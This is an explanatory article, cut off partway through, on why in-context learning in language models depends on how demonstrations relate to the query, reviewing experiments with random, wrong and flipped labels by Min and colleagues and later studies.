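# Why in-context learning depends on how closely the demonstrations match the query

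## What in-context learning is, and how demonstrations can differ from the query

In-context learning is a language model's use of examples in its prompt to do a task, with no change to the model. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for instance, someone can type in a few reviews with their correct labels, then a new review without one, and the model supplies the missing label. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the method widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on dozens of tasks without retraining it for any of them. A model's accuracy depends on which examples it is given, and Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that even correct examples can make it less accurate than having none. The examples can differ from the new input in several ways at once.

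### The model

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of one. To generate text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Large language models are neural networks, and what they have learned is stored in their weights, the numbers (often billions) they use to compute output from input.

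In pretraining, developers have the network predict each token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, using the tokens before it, and adjust the weights to make the right token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text and so may not answer a request. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of an early GPT model that responded to "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and the resulting instruction-tuned model does translate the phrase. The distinction matters when reading experiments, because they don't all use the same kind of model. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, used the base version of GPT-3, while Qiu and colleagues worked mostly with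 instruction-tuned models.

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a token or a longer text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together, so programs can measure how alike two sentences are by comparing their embeddings.

A hidden state is the vector that one layer of the network outputs for one token. The network passes each token's vector through its layers in order, so every token has a hidden state at every layer. The network predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state at the final layer.

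The network uses attention to update a token's vector with information from earlier tokens. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use to introduce it, the new vector is a weighted sum of the current and earlier tokens' vectors, with more weight on those more similar to the current token's. Attention is how a label near the top of a prompt can affect an answer at the bottom.

### A film-review prompt

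A prompt is the text a user gives the model. Here is one for the film-review task, with invented reviews:

```
Review: A tender, funny film with a perfect last scene.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours of shouting and no plot.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Slow to start, but I left the cinema smiling.
Sentiment:
```

The first two reviews, each with its label, are demonstrations. The last review is the query, the new input that the model must answer. Prompting with a few demonstrations is called few-shot prompting, and prompting with only an instruction or the bare question is called zero-shot prompting. Brown and colleagues typically fitted 10 to 100 demonstrations into their few-shot prompts, many more than the two used here.

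To read off the answer, a program can compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative" and take the larger, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. Write x for an input and y for a label, let there be k demonstrations, and let C be the set of permitted labels. The prediction is then

ŷ = the y in C that maximises p_θ(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_q)

where x_q is the query and θ stands for the weights. The demonstrations appear only to the right of the bar, as text on which the model conditions its prediction, and θ is the same before and after. Older work in machine learning used "few-shot learning" for something else, the adjustment of a model's parameters on a handful of examples, and *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) draws the line between the two at exactly this point. Whatever the model picks up from the demonstrations is gone when the prompt is gone.

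### Where the demonstrations and the query come from

It helps to picture each demonstration as the result of two random steps. First someone picks a review from some source, and P_D(x) is the probability of picking review x. Then someone labels it, and P_D(y|x) is the probability that review x gets label y. The query comes about in the same way, with distributions of its own:

demonstrations: (x, y) drawn from P_D(x) P_D(y|x)

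query and its correct answer: (x, y) drawn from P_Q(x) P_Q(y|x)

The model sees the query's x, and the experimenter withholds the y to check the model's answer. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) uses a similar setup, in which the demonstrations come from a joint distribution over inputs and labels and the query comes from a separate distribution.

The labelling step is a probability, P(y|x), because labels are sometimes a matter of judgement. Ten people labelling "Not bad, for a sequel" might split seven to three, and P(y|x) can represent that split. A fixed rule that gives each input exactly one correct label is the special case in which that label has probability 1, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes in its setup.

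In the matched case both factors agree: P_D(x) = P_Q(x) and P_D(y|x) = P_Q(y|x). The film prompt above is matched if all three reviews come from the same site and the same people would label them. Now change only the inputs of the demonstrations, and leave the query as it was:

```
Review: These boots kept my feet dry all winter.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The kettle leaked on the second day.
Sentiment: negative
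```

Input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, occurs when the demonstrations and the query have different distributions of inputs but the same labelling rule, so P_D(x) ≠ P_Q(x) while P_D(y|x) = P_Q(y|x). For example, the demonstrations might be product reviews and the query a film review, with praise labelled "positive" and complaints labelled "negative" in both. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, illustrates this shift with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The features that indicate the label can still differ, as when "unpredictable" is usually praise in a review of a film's plot but a complaint in a review of a kettle.

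Next, keep the film reviews and change only the rule:

```
Review: A tender, funny film with a perfect last scene.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Two hours of shouting and no plot.
Sentiment: positive
```

If the demonstrations have flipped labels but the correct answer to the query still follows the ordinary rule, the prompt has a mapping shift, usually called concept shift in machine learning. In this case P_D(x) = P_Q(x), but P_D(y|x) ≠ P_Q(y|x). With two labels, flipping them means P_D(y|x) = 1 − P_Q(y|x). A footnote in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) uses this example to show that two tasks can share every input and still directly conflict.

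Whether flipped demonstration labels create a mapping shift depends on the answer key. If the experimenter flips the key too, so that the correct response to a happy review is "negative", the demonstrations and query agree and there is no mapping shift. A model can do well on this flipped task only by task learning, which means picking up from the demonstrations a rule it did not already have. On the ordinary task it may need only task recognition, which means using the demonstrations to identify a task it already knows from pretraining. An experiment with flipped labels therefore measures different things depending on the answer key.

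Random labels disturb the mapping less than flipped labels do. The experimenter draws each demonstration's label by chance, so P_D(y|x) is one half for each label regardless of the review. About half of the demonstrations still have the correct label, whereas with flipped labels none do. Mapping shifts also happen unintentionally, for example when the person who labelled the demonstrations counted three-star reviews as positive and the person who wrote the answer key did not.

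Demonstrations and queries can also differ in label proportions. For example, six of eight demonstrations might be positive reviews when only half of the queries are. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) defines this shift as P_D(y) ≠ P_Q(y) with P(x|y) unchanged, so positive reviews read the same in both sets but are more common among the demonstrations. Its example is a program that learns to detect pneumonia from X-rays taken in summer, when the disease is rare, and is then used on X-rays taken in winter.

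One might expect the labelling rule to survive such a change untouched, but it does so only for clear-cut inputs. By Bayes' rule,

P(positive | x) = P(x | positive) P(positive) / [P(x | positive) P(positive) + P(x | negative) P(negative)]

A review that only a satisfied viewer would write has P(x | negative) = 0, so its probability of being positive is 1 regardless of the label proportions. A review that satisfied and dissatisfied viewers are equally likely to write, such as "It is what it is", has a probability of being positive equal to P(positive), which is one half among the queries and three quarters among the demonstrations. A difference in label proportions therefore mostly changes which inputs appear, with a small shift in the mapping from inputs to labels on the ambiguous ones.

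### Label words and format

The two factors describe where the pairs come from. To become a prompt the pairs also have to be written down, and that brings in two properties which belong to the text of the prompt. The label space is the set of permitted labels, C in the formula above, and for a language model it is a set of actual words. The next version keeps the reviews and the grouping and changes only the words:

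```
Review: A tender, funny film with a perfect last scene.
Sentiment: strong

Review: Two hours of shouting and no plot.
Sentiment: weak
```

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on this pattern with diffusion language models, which fill in text differently from the left-to-right models described above. Its demonstrations come from SST-2, a standard dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The experiment replaces the label words with other pairs of opposites, such as strong/weak and correct/wrong, and keeps everything else fixed. If the query is scored on the new words, the prompt is unusual but consistent, whereas if it is scored on the old words, the right answer is not among the labels in the demonstrations.

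Formally, flipping labels is a kind of renaming, a one-for-one replacement that swaps "positive" and "negative". The two prompts differ for a language model because "positive" and "negative" already have meanings from pretraining, and the flipped prompt contradicts them. "Strong" and "weak" also have meanings, which happen to line up fairly well with praise and complaint, so the choice of label words is never quite neutral.

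Format is the layout of the prompt, above all the pairing of each input with a label. It too can change while everything else stays put:

```
Reviews:
A tender, funny film with a perfect last scene.
Two hours of shouting and no plot.

Sentiments:
positive
negative
```

This prompt has the same reviews, labels and rule as the matched prompt, and a reader can recover the pairs by counting down both lists. But it lacks the repeated pattern of a review followed immediately by its label, which the model is supposed to complete for the query. Smaller changes of format include a different separator between demonstrations or a different word in place of "Sentiment". The division of a demonstration set used here is based on that of Min and colleagues, who split it into input distribution, input-label mapping, label space and format. They tested larger changes of format by leaving out all the labels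 or all the inputs. Leaving out the labels removes the label space as well as the pairing, so that prompt differs from the matched one in more than layout.

### Similarity to one particular query

Similarity compares one demonstration with one query, usually by the distance or angle between their sentence embeddings, whereas input shift compares two distributions. Schoch and Ji (2025) define similarity as a pairwise comparison in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, a survey of research on demonstration data, and distinguish it from diversity, which concerns how the demonstrations relate to one another.

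Demonstrations can come from the same distribution as the query without resembling it. Suppose the query and two demonstrations are drawn at random from a large pool of film reviews. The query may be about a slow documentary and the demonstrations about a superhero film and a musical. Searching the pool for the two reviews nearest to the query would probably turn up reviews of other documentaries, or reviews by other viewers who came to like a slow film. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) built their prompts from a single training set. For each test question, they measured the distance between its embedding and that of every training example, then made one prompt from the 10 nearest examples and another from the 10 farthest. These examples are not random draws from the pool, because they were chosen by their distance from the query. But both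 prompts use the same pool, so the kind of input and the labelling rule in the pool cannot explain a difference between their results.

Demonstrations can also be close to the query even when they come from a different distribution. "This board game is slow to start, but we finished it smiling" is a product review, but its embedding may well be closer to the query in the film prompt than those of most film reviews. Qiu and colleagues edited sentences from SST-2 to reverse their sentiment, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. The edited sentences follow the same labelling rule but come from a different input distribution, one full of negations. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a sentence and its edited version was still 0.919, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

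### The prompt and the pretraining data

The differences so far are between the demonstrations and the query. A prompt as a whole can also differ from the text the model was pretrained on, even when its demonstrations match the query perfectly. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a prompt that lists people and their nationalities. A biography on the web typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but the prompt moves from a name to a nationality and then to another name. As a result, "German" is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", which hardly ever happens in ordinary writing. The film prompt is unusual in the same way, since few web pages list unrelated one-line reviews with a line beginning "Sentiment:" under each.

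Papers do not always use the same terms for these two gaps. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) calls the difference in inputs between demonstrations and query "query shift", and uses "task shift" only for the difference between pretraining data and prompt. Either gap can change without the other. Replacing the film demonstrations with product reviews creates an input shift but probably leaves the prompt about as far from ordinary web text as before. Changing the separator between demonstrations can move the whole prompt closer to that text or further from it, even if the reviews and labels stay the same.

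## What demonstrations supply besides correct labels

Besides two correct answers, the film prompt contains two example reviews, the two permitted label words, and a layout in which a label follows each review. Min and colleagues measured how much each of these contributes to the gain from demonstrations. They first replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that scores barely fell. Then they removed the other properties one at a time. Their models date from 2022 or before, and all but one are base models, so the results describe how language models of that period used demonstrations.

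### Six models and two ways of scoring an answer

The experiments use six language models: GPT-2 Large and MetaICL, with 774 million weights each; GPT-J, with 6 billion; two fairseq models, with 6.7 and 13 billion; and GPT-3, assumed to have 175 billion. Each was run with two methods, direct and channel. The reported total of twelve models counts each combination separately.

The direct method compares label probabilities, as described above for the film prompt. The channel method instead puts each label before the query and compares the query's probability after each one. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method for prompts. In its example, the review is "A three-hour cinema master class" and the labels are "It was great" and "It was terrible". The method predicts "It was great" if the review is more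 probable after those words than after "It was terrible".

Bayes' rule connects the two methods:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every label, and the channel method assumes that all labels are equally common, so the label with the highest P(x | y) also has the highest P(y | x). The demonstrations turn round too, with each label written before its input:

direct: ŷ = the y in C that maximises p_θ(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_q)

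channel: ŷ = the y in C that maximises p_θ(x_q | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y)

The direct method requires the model to predict a label, while the channel method requires it to predict the input text, with labels appearing only as text it conditions on. Much in the later experiments depends on this difference.

The channel method was steadier than the direct method for small models. With GPT-2 Large and demonstrations from SST-2, it averaged 85.0% over 20 runs with different label wordings and demonstrations, and its worst run scored 83.1%. The direct method averaged 58.9%, and its worst run scored 50.6%, about chance.

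MetaICL is the only model that is not a base model. It is GPT-2 Large with further training in in-context learning. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, picked one dataset at a time from a large collection, joined k + 1 of its labelled examples into one sequence, and adjusted the weights to make the last label more probable given everything before it. They repeated this for 30,000 steps, using 61 datasets in the setting closest to the later experiments. The model was therefore trained to do what it has to do at test time, but on different tasks.

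The 2022 study used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice. The classification tasks include sentiment analysis, hate speech detection, paraphrase detection, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The multiple-choice tasks are question answering and sentence completion. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the dataset's training examples, and Min and colleagues repeated every run with five different draws. They used only six datasets and three draws for the 13-billion-parameter fairseq model and GPT-3, which were expensive to run. They scored multiple choice by accuracy and classification by macro-F1. Macro-F1 gives each label a score that combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with what share of that label's inputs it finds, then averages the scores, so a model can't do well just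 by always choosing the most common label.

### Correct, random and wrong labels

The main comparison in "Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" (Min et al., 2022) uses three prompts: the query alone, the query after 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, and the query after the same 16 inputs with labels drawn at random from the label space. Correct demonstrations generally worked better than none. Replacing their labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. For MetaICL the drop was only 0.1 to 0.9 points.

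Whether a loss of 2.6 points is small depends on how much the demonstrations had added. In the MetaICL experiments, 16 demonstrations raised GPT-2 Large's average on 26 low-resource datasets from 34.8 to 38.2 with the direct method and from 36.5 to 43.1 with the channel method, gains of 3.4 and 6.6 points. A loss of 2 or 3 points is a sizeable share of those gains, but MetaICL's loss of less than a point is small.

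Some combinations of model and method also gained little or nothing from correct demonstrations. With the direct method, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so they couldn't get much worse when the labels were scrambled. With the channel method, the larger fairseq model did better with no demonstrations than with correct ones. Min and colleagues noticed these cases and gave them less weight.

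The main result held when they used prompt wordings written by hand for each dataset instead of their bare default. It also held for 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. The gap between scores with correct and random labels was 0.8 to 1.6 points, except for classification with only 4 demonstrations, where it was 4.4 points and results varied a lot. Beyond 8 demonstrations, scores hardly rose with either kind of label. They suspect that more examples mainly help a learner work out the labelling rule, and that a few are enough to convey everything else.

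Part of the loss from random labels may come from changing the label proportions rather than from breaking the pairing of inputs and labels. Drawing labels uniformly changes these proportions when some labels are more common than others. When Min and colleagues instead drew random labels in the dataset's true proportions, the loss shrank from 5.0 to 3.5 points for GPT-J and from 1.9 to 1.3 for MetaICL, both with the channel method.

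Random labels are, however, a fairly gentle test, since about half of them are correct in a two-label task. With 16 demonstrations, the correct labels are even in the majority in roughly two prompts out of five. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, ran 16 of the same datasets on newer models of about a billion weights and got nearly the same curves from shuffled labels as from labels that were half correct. (They also found that scores varied a good deal with the share of correct labels, one of several later results that dispute the original finding.)

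A model could use every input-label pairing in the prompt and still lose little accuracy when the labels are random. Suppose, as an invented example, that pretraining gives a model 8 units of evidence for the right label of a review. Each correctly labelled demonstration adds 1 unit, and each wrongly labelled one subtracts 1. With 16 correct labels, the total is 24 and the model answers correctly. With random labels, the demonstrations roughly cancel, so the total stays near 8 and falls below zero in only about 1% of prompts. With 16 wrong labels, the total is −8 and the answer is always wrong, which reveals that the model uses the pairings.

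Min and colleagues did run that harder test, on five classification and four multiple-choice datasets, replacing every correct label with an incorrect one. They report how much of the gain from demonstrations survived, which is

(score with the altered demonstrations − score with none) / (score with correct demonstrations − score with none)

When every demonstration had a wrong label, MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and 100% in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. In classification, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points, which implies that it used the pairing of inputs with labels, but it still did significantly better than with no demonstrations.

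The test is harshest on three of the five classification datasets because they have only two labels, so every wrong label is the opposite of the correct one. In the other two datasets, which have three labels, the program picked one of the two wrong labels at random for each demonstration, so the prompt had no consistent false rule for the model to learn.

In multiple choice, the small losses from random answers are less surprising than they look. One of the questions is "What creates a valley?", and the options are feet, rock, water and sand. A model could not learn that the answer is water from sixteen other questions with their correct answers. It has to know that already, and the demonstrations can do little more than show that a question is coming and that a short answer should follow. Random answers are wrong more often here than in a two-label task, since most of the options are wrong,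 but they replace correct answers that would have helped little.

### Taking away the inputs or the label words

If correct labels account for only a small part of the gain, the rest must come from something the prompts with random labels still have. To identify it, Min and colleagues tested another set of prompts on the same nine datasets.

| Demonstrations | Inputs | Label words | Input-label pairs | Labels correct |
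|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | from the dataset | the task's own | yes | yes |
| Random labels | from the dataset | the task's own | yes | only by chance |
| Outside inputs | unrelated sentences | the task's own | yes | no |
| Random words | from the dataset | random English words | yes | no |
| Inputs alone | from the dataset | none | no | no |
| Labels alone | none | the task's own | no | no |

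The fair comparison for a prompt full of unrelated sentences is the random-label prompt, because an unrelated sentence has no correct label. As a Stanford AI Lab post on the experiment points out, neither prompt has the correct mapping from inputs to labels, and they differ only in where the inputs come from.

Min and colleagues drew the outside inputs from random sentences in CC-News, a large collection of news text, and matched their length to the query's. In a task about the tone of financial news, one demonstration pairs "Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition." with the label "neutral". These inputs lowered scores by 3 to 16 points for GPT-J with both methods and for MetaICL with the channel method. GPT-J with the direct method did worse on multiple choice with these inputs than with no demonstrations. MetaICL with the direct method was hardly affected. Min and colleagues suggest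 that familiar kinds of input make the task more like ordinary text prediction, which is one of the explanations based on the whole prompt.

This experiment changes the demonstrations more drastically than input shift, which leaves the labelling rule intact. Here the sentences are unrelated to the task, and the labels are unrelated to the sentences. The experiment shows that relevant inputs help these models, but not how much worse a model performs when its demonstrations are correct but come from a neighbouring field.

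Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, made a similar change with four demonstrations and ten models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and found smaller drops in performance. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with random web sentences lowered GPT-J's average from 42.6 to 40.7. The largest base model, Llama-2-70B, was an exception, falling from 64.5 to 50.5. Their prompts also included a written description of the task and a short question after each input, such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?" These additions probably make the model less dependent on the demonstrations to identify the kind of text it is given.

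To test how much the label words matter, Min and colleagues kept the dataset's inputs but replaced its labels with random English words, using as many different words as the task has labels. "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price" might get the label "wave". With the direct method, scores were 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the real label space. With the channel method, they were 0 to 2 points lower, and sometimes higher.

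The two formulas suggest why. The direct method requires the model to give a high probability to "positive" or "negative", and demonstrations that end in "wave" and "unanimity" don't prepare it for either. The channel method requires it to predict the words of a financial news item after a label, and the demonstrations still contain plenty of financial news. The direct method also lost points on the multiple-choice tasks, which have no fixed set of labels. Min and colleagues think that the answers to a given set of questions still share a style, such as object names like "Bolts" and "Screws" in one science quiz, and that the model picks up that style.

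Random words lowered scores far more in Shivagunde and colleagues' experiments than in Min and colleagues'. Nine of the ten models averaged between 38.9 and 64.5 with real labels, but between 1.2 and 7.9 with random words. The tenth, the instruction-tuned OPT-30B-IML-MAX, fell from 67.7 to 46.5. The scoring explains much of the difference between the two studies. Min and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model that gave "wave" the highest probability was still marked correct if it ranked the right label, "positive", above "negative". Shivagunde and colleagues had the model write its answer freely and accepted only an exact match in the classification tasks, so a model that wrote a random word got no credit.

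Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave base models of up to 8 billion weights eight demonstrations such as "barks, fetches sticks", each labelled with one of five nonsense or unrelated words, including "foo" and "vex". The models then put 42 to 67% of their probability for the next token on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the right answer. Without demonstrations, the same kind of model could usually tell a dog from a cat.

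Which labels appear can matter more than whether they are correct. In a version with four animals, accuracy was 78–92% with balanced, correct labels, but 0% when Liu labelled all eight demonstrations with the same wrong animal. Random labels reduced accuracy to 45–73%, a larger drop than Min and colleagues found. Accuracy stayed well above zero because the right animal was usually still among the labels.

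### Taking away the pairs

In the last two rows of the table, the query follows either 16 inputs with no labels or 16 labels with no inputs. Both prompts did about as badly as a prompt with no demonstrations, or worse.

With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of the gain from demonstrations in classification, and 82% in multiple choice, when its demonstrations were random sentences from an outside corpus paired with random labels. For example, if scores rose from 30 with no demonstrations to 40 with correct ones, keeping 95% of the gain would mean scoring 39.5 with demonstrations that contain no information about which inputs should get which label.

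When a prompt puts an unrelated sentence before each label and the labels are in random order, only the label words have to do with the task. A prompt with the same labels, also in random order, but no sentences did significantly worse. The unrelated sentences can't teach the model anything about the task, so the benefit of adding them must come from the layout they create, in which some text precedes each label just as the query precedes the missing one. Min and colleagues think that a run of such pairs leads the model to continue the pattern by supplying a label.

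The pattern reversed with the channel method. With the dataset's own inputs and random English words as labels, MetaICL kept 82% of its gain in classification and 86% in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 87% and 75%. Scores were significantly worse when Min and colleagues removed the words and kept only the inputs. In each method, then, the models needed realistic examples of what they had to predict, but not of what they conditioned on, as long as something took its place.

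But the 95% applies only to MetaICL, which was trained for thousands of steps to predict the last label in a row of input-label pairs. Min and colleagues suspect that this taught it to rely on the easiest parts of a prompt to use, the format and the kind of text it must produce, and to neglect the rest. GPT-J, which had no such training, did worse on multiple choice with the same unrelated sentences than with no demonstrations at all.

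Shivagunde and colleagues found another effect of layout. Their full prompt had a short question after every input, including the query. When they deleted the question from all four demonstrations but kept it after the query, Llama-7B's average score fell from 47.4 to 17.9 and Llama-2-70B's from 64.5 to 35.1. Putting it back into one demonstration raised the scores to 42.7 and 62.0. They describe this as a benefit of repeated text, which appeared even when the "question" was a string of random words. The results also fit the simpler description that a demonstration helps when it has the same layout as the query.

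Min and colleagues also tested a prompt that used the query itself as the input of all 16 demonstrations, each with a random label. These inputs matched the query exactly, and by the earlier results random labels should have done little harm. But the prompt did significantly worse than most of the other prompts with demonstrations. The researchers think the repeated sentence works like a separator between the labels, so the prompt no longer reads as a series of separate examples. The conflicting labels may also have contributed. In a two-label task, about eight copies of the query would have each label, so a model that copies the label from an earlier occurrence of the query would do no better than chance.

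### From small losses to "the model does not rely on the mapping"

In their introduction, Min and colleagues write that the random-label experiment strongly suggests the model "does not rely on the input-label mapping in the demonstrations". A little further on, they say only that the model doesn't rely on the mapping "as much as we thought". The experiments support this weaker claim much better.

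Demonstrations with random labels usually give most of the benefit of correct ones, so correct labels were not necessary for most of the gain. This is well supported as an average over these datasets and models, though some combinations were near chance anyway.

It also follows that the models had learned the labelling rules beforehand, in pretraining or, for MetaICL, perhaps also in its extra training. They could not have learned them from prompts with random labels, which contain no usable information about which reviews are positive, or from prompts with only wrong labels, which are misleading. The demonstrations help a model recognise the task and answer in the expected form. This is called task recognition, and the evidence for it is good.

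A small loss from wrong labels doesn't show that the models ignore the mapping when it is correct. A model may be able to get the mapping from either its weights or the prompt, and perform nearly as well with only one of them. Removing one would then hurt performance only slightly, even if the model had been using both. In classification, GPT-J lost almost 10 points with wrong labels, which is direct evidence that the pairing of inputs and labels influenced its answers. MetaICL lost almost nothing, so the claim that it ignores the mapping is close to true.

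Min and colleagues also ask whether models learn from a prompt at all. If learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the examples, they say their findings suggest that the models "do not learn new tasks at test time". If it also includes adapting to a kind of input, a set of labels and a format, then the models do learn. The experiments could hardly have shown learning in the strict sense, because they contain no new tasks. Sentiment, paraphrase and hate speech are common on the web, so a model already knows these tasks and doesn't need to learn them from 16 examples. The Stanford AI Lab post mentions a test by Frieda Rong in which GPT-3 had to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. The model got almost everything right, and it could only have found that rule in the prompt.

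The researchers acknowledge this limit in their reply to the paper's reviewers. They expect the result to hold only where pretraining has already given the model some notion of how inputs and labels go together. For other problems, they consider in-context learning risky and suggest collecting labelled data and retraining the model. For familiar tasks, they conclude that someone with unlabelled inputs can attach random labels to them, use the result as demonstrations, and do nearly as well as with correctly labelled ones.

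### What the averages leave out

The figures of 2.6 and 1.7 points are averages over many datasets, and Min and colleagues point out that individual datasets may behave differently. On financial_phrasebank, a set of sentences from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points when random labels replaced the correct ones. Several hate speech datasets also had clear gaps. Min and colleagues don't explain what sets these datasets apart. Their labels may follow conventions that a model can't guess from the label words, such as whether a plain report of rising revenue counts as positive or neutral. If so, the model could learn those conventions only from the demonstrations.

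The other gap is that every dataset in the study has a short list of permitted answers, so none requires the model to write a summary, a translation or a solution. Min and colleagues expected correct outputs to be unnecessary for those tasks too, but did not test this because they saw no clean way to do it. Replacing a summary with a randomly chosen text breaks the link to the article, but it also changes what the outputs look like, which their own results suggest is important. They cite a related experiment by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh on demonstrations that include worked reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with that of another example lowered performance substantially, while faulty equations lowered it less than one might expect. Shivagunde and colleagues later included two generation tasks in their study, but tried wrong labels only on the classification tasks.

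## When the pairing of inputs and labels matters

Random labels lowered the scores of Min and colleagues' models by only about two points on average, but GPT-J's score fell by nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial news sentences. Later researchers studied individual datasets, larger models, and consistently wrong labels, and found many cases in which the pairing of inputs and labels determines the model's answer. Most of their experiments use a mapping shift.

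### Two measures of label correctness

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) covers 17 classification datasets and two main models, GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. The researchers object that averaging over datasets hides how differently they behave, and that small changes in set-up alter the result. Wrong labels lowered scores only slightly when the researchers used the channel method and measured macro-F1 on five of the datasets, but much more when they used the direct method and measured accuracy on all 17.

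To put a number on the damage, the researchers gave each model 16 demonstrations, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% had correct labels, and fitted a straight line to the scores:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of demonstrations with correct labels)

The slope β₁ is the sensitivity. In the TREC dataset, for example, the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a number or a location. GPT-J's accuracy on TREC was 17.9, 30.2, 39.0, 46.9 and 49.2% at the five levels of label correctness. A line fitted to those points has a slope of 0.32, so each additional percentage point of correct labels raises accuracy by about a third of a point. The average slope over all 17 datasets was 0.309 in the researchers' own set-up. Slopes for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, on a set of hate speech posts.

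A slope of 0.3 means more on a task where demonstrations add 5 points than on one where they add 50. The researchers therefore also use the ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER, which compares the loss from random labels with the whole gain from demonstrations:

GLER = (gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot)

Here "gold" is the score with correct labels. On TREC, GPT-J scores 49.24 with gold labels, 28.08 with random labels and 21.60 zero-shot, so GLER is 21.16 / 27.64, or 0.77. Random labels therefore preserved 23% of the gain over zero-shot. Min and colleagues report this preserved share, which equals 1 − GLER when the altered demonstrations have random labels.

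The researchers clip GLER to between 0 and 1. On the financial news dataset, GPT-J scored 71.0% with correct labels, 29.6% with no demonstrations and 20.2% with random labels. Because random labels did worse than no demonstrations, the formula gives 1.23, which they clip to 1.

### Tasks that look insensitive, and datasets that look too sensitive

Incorrect labels can't make a model much worse if it is already guessing, as some of Min and colleagues' models were. One of the 17 datasets asks whether two medical questions mean the same thing, and GPT-J scored between 44.9 and 50.9% on it at every level of label correctness. The sensitivity is close to zero because the model is guessing, so it doesn't show that the model can do this task without correct labels. The models barely beat guessing on the datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1, and including such datasets in an average makes labels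 look less important.

The opposite error is also possible, and it affects the most dramatic figures in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. On the hate speech posts, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 80.5% with correct labels to 14.0% with only wrong ones, but the model was mostly following how often each label appeared. Most of these posts contain no hate speech. With no demonstrations, GPT-J scored 89.5%, and its macro-F1 of 47.2 is exactly what a model gets by always giving the most common label. When the researchers shuffled the correct labels among the 16 inputs, which breaks the pairs but preserves the proportions, it scored 87.7%, better than with the pairs intact. GLER doesn't reflect the drop from wrong labels on this dataset. Since correct demonstrations did worse than none, the formula gives a negative number, which clipping turns into 0.

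A dataset of comments about race has the same problem. With correct labels, GPT-J's accuracy was 78.2% in all five draws of demonstrations, and its macro-F1 was 43.9, again the score of a model that always gives the most common label. Random labels cut accuracy by 23 points to 55.2% but barely changed macro-F1, which was 43.5. Neither measure shows that the model had learned to recognise hate speech.

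The researchers suspected that label proportions were inflating their results, so they balanced the demonstration labels on the imbalanced datasets. Sensitivity dropped but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. Their broader claim passes this check, though the 0.815 is weak evidence for it.

They also found that the channel method makes a model less sensitive, as does calibration, which corrects the label probabilities for the model's general preference for certain words. A more detailed task description lowers sensitivity too, presumably because the model then has less to work out from the demonstrations. Adding demonstrations raises both sensitivity and accuracy.

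### Flipped labels and model size

Flipped labels are a harder test than random labels because random labels partly cancel out. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) flipped an increasing share of the demonstration labels but kept the original labels for scoring. They used six two-label tasks, including sentiment analysis and spotting duplicate questions, with 16 demonstrations per label in each prompt.

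Because the answer key still follows the ordinary rule, a score well below 50% means that the model has learned the flipped one. A model that ignores the demonstrations and relies on pretraining scores well above 50%, and one that guesses scores about 50%. A model that has learned the flipped rule detects that a review is full of praise and answers "negative", which the key counts as wrong. If such a model scores 80% with correct labels and flips every prediction, it scores 20%. Guessing can't produce a score that low on average, because a model has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to avoid the right ones so reliably.

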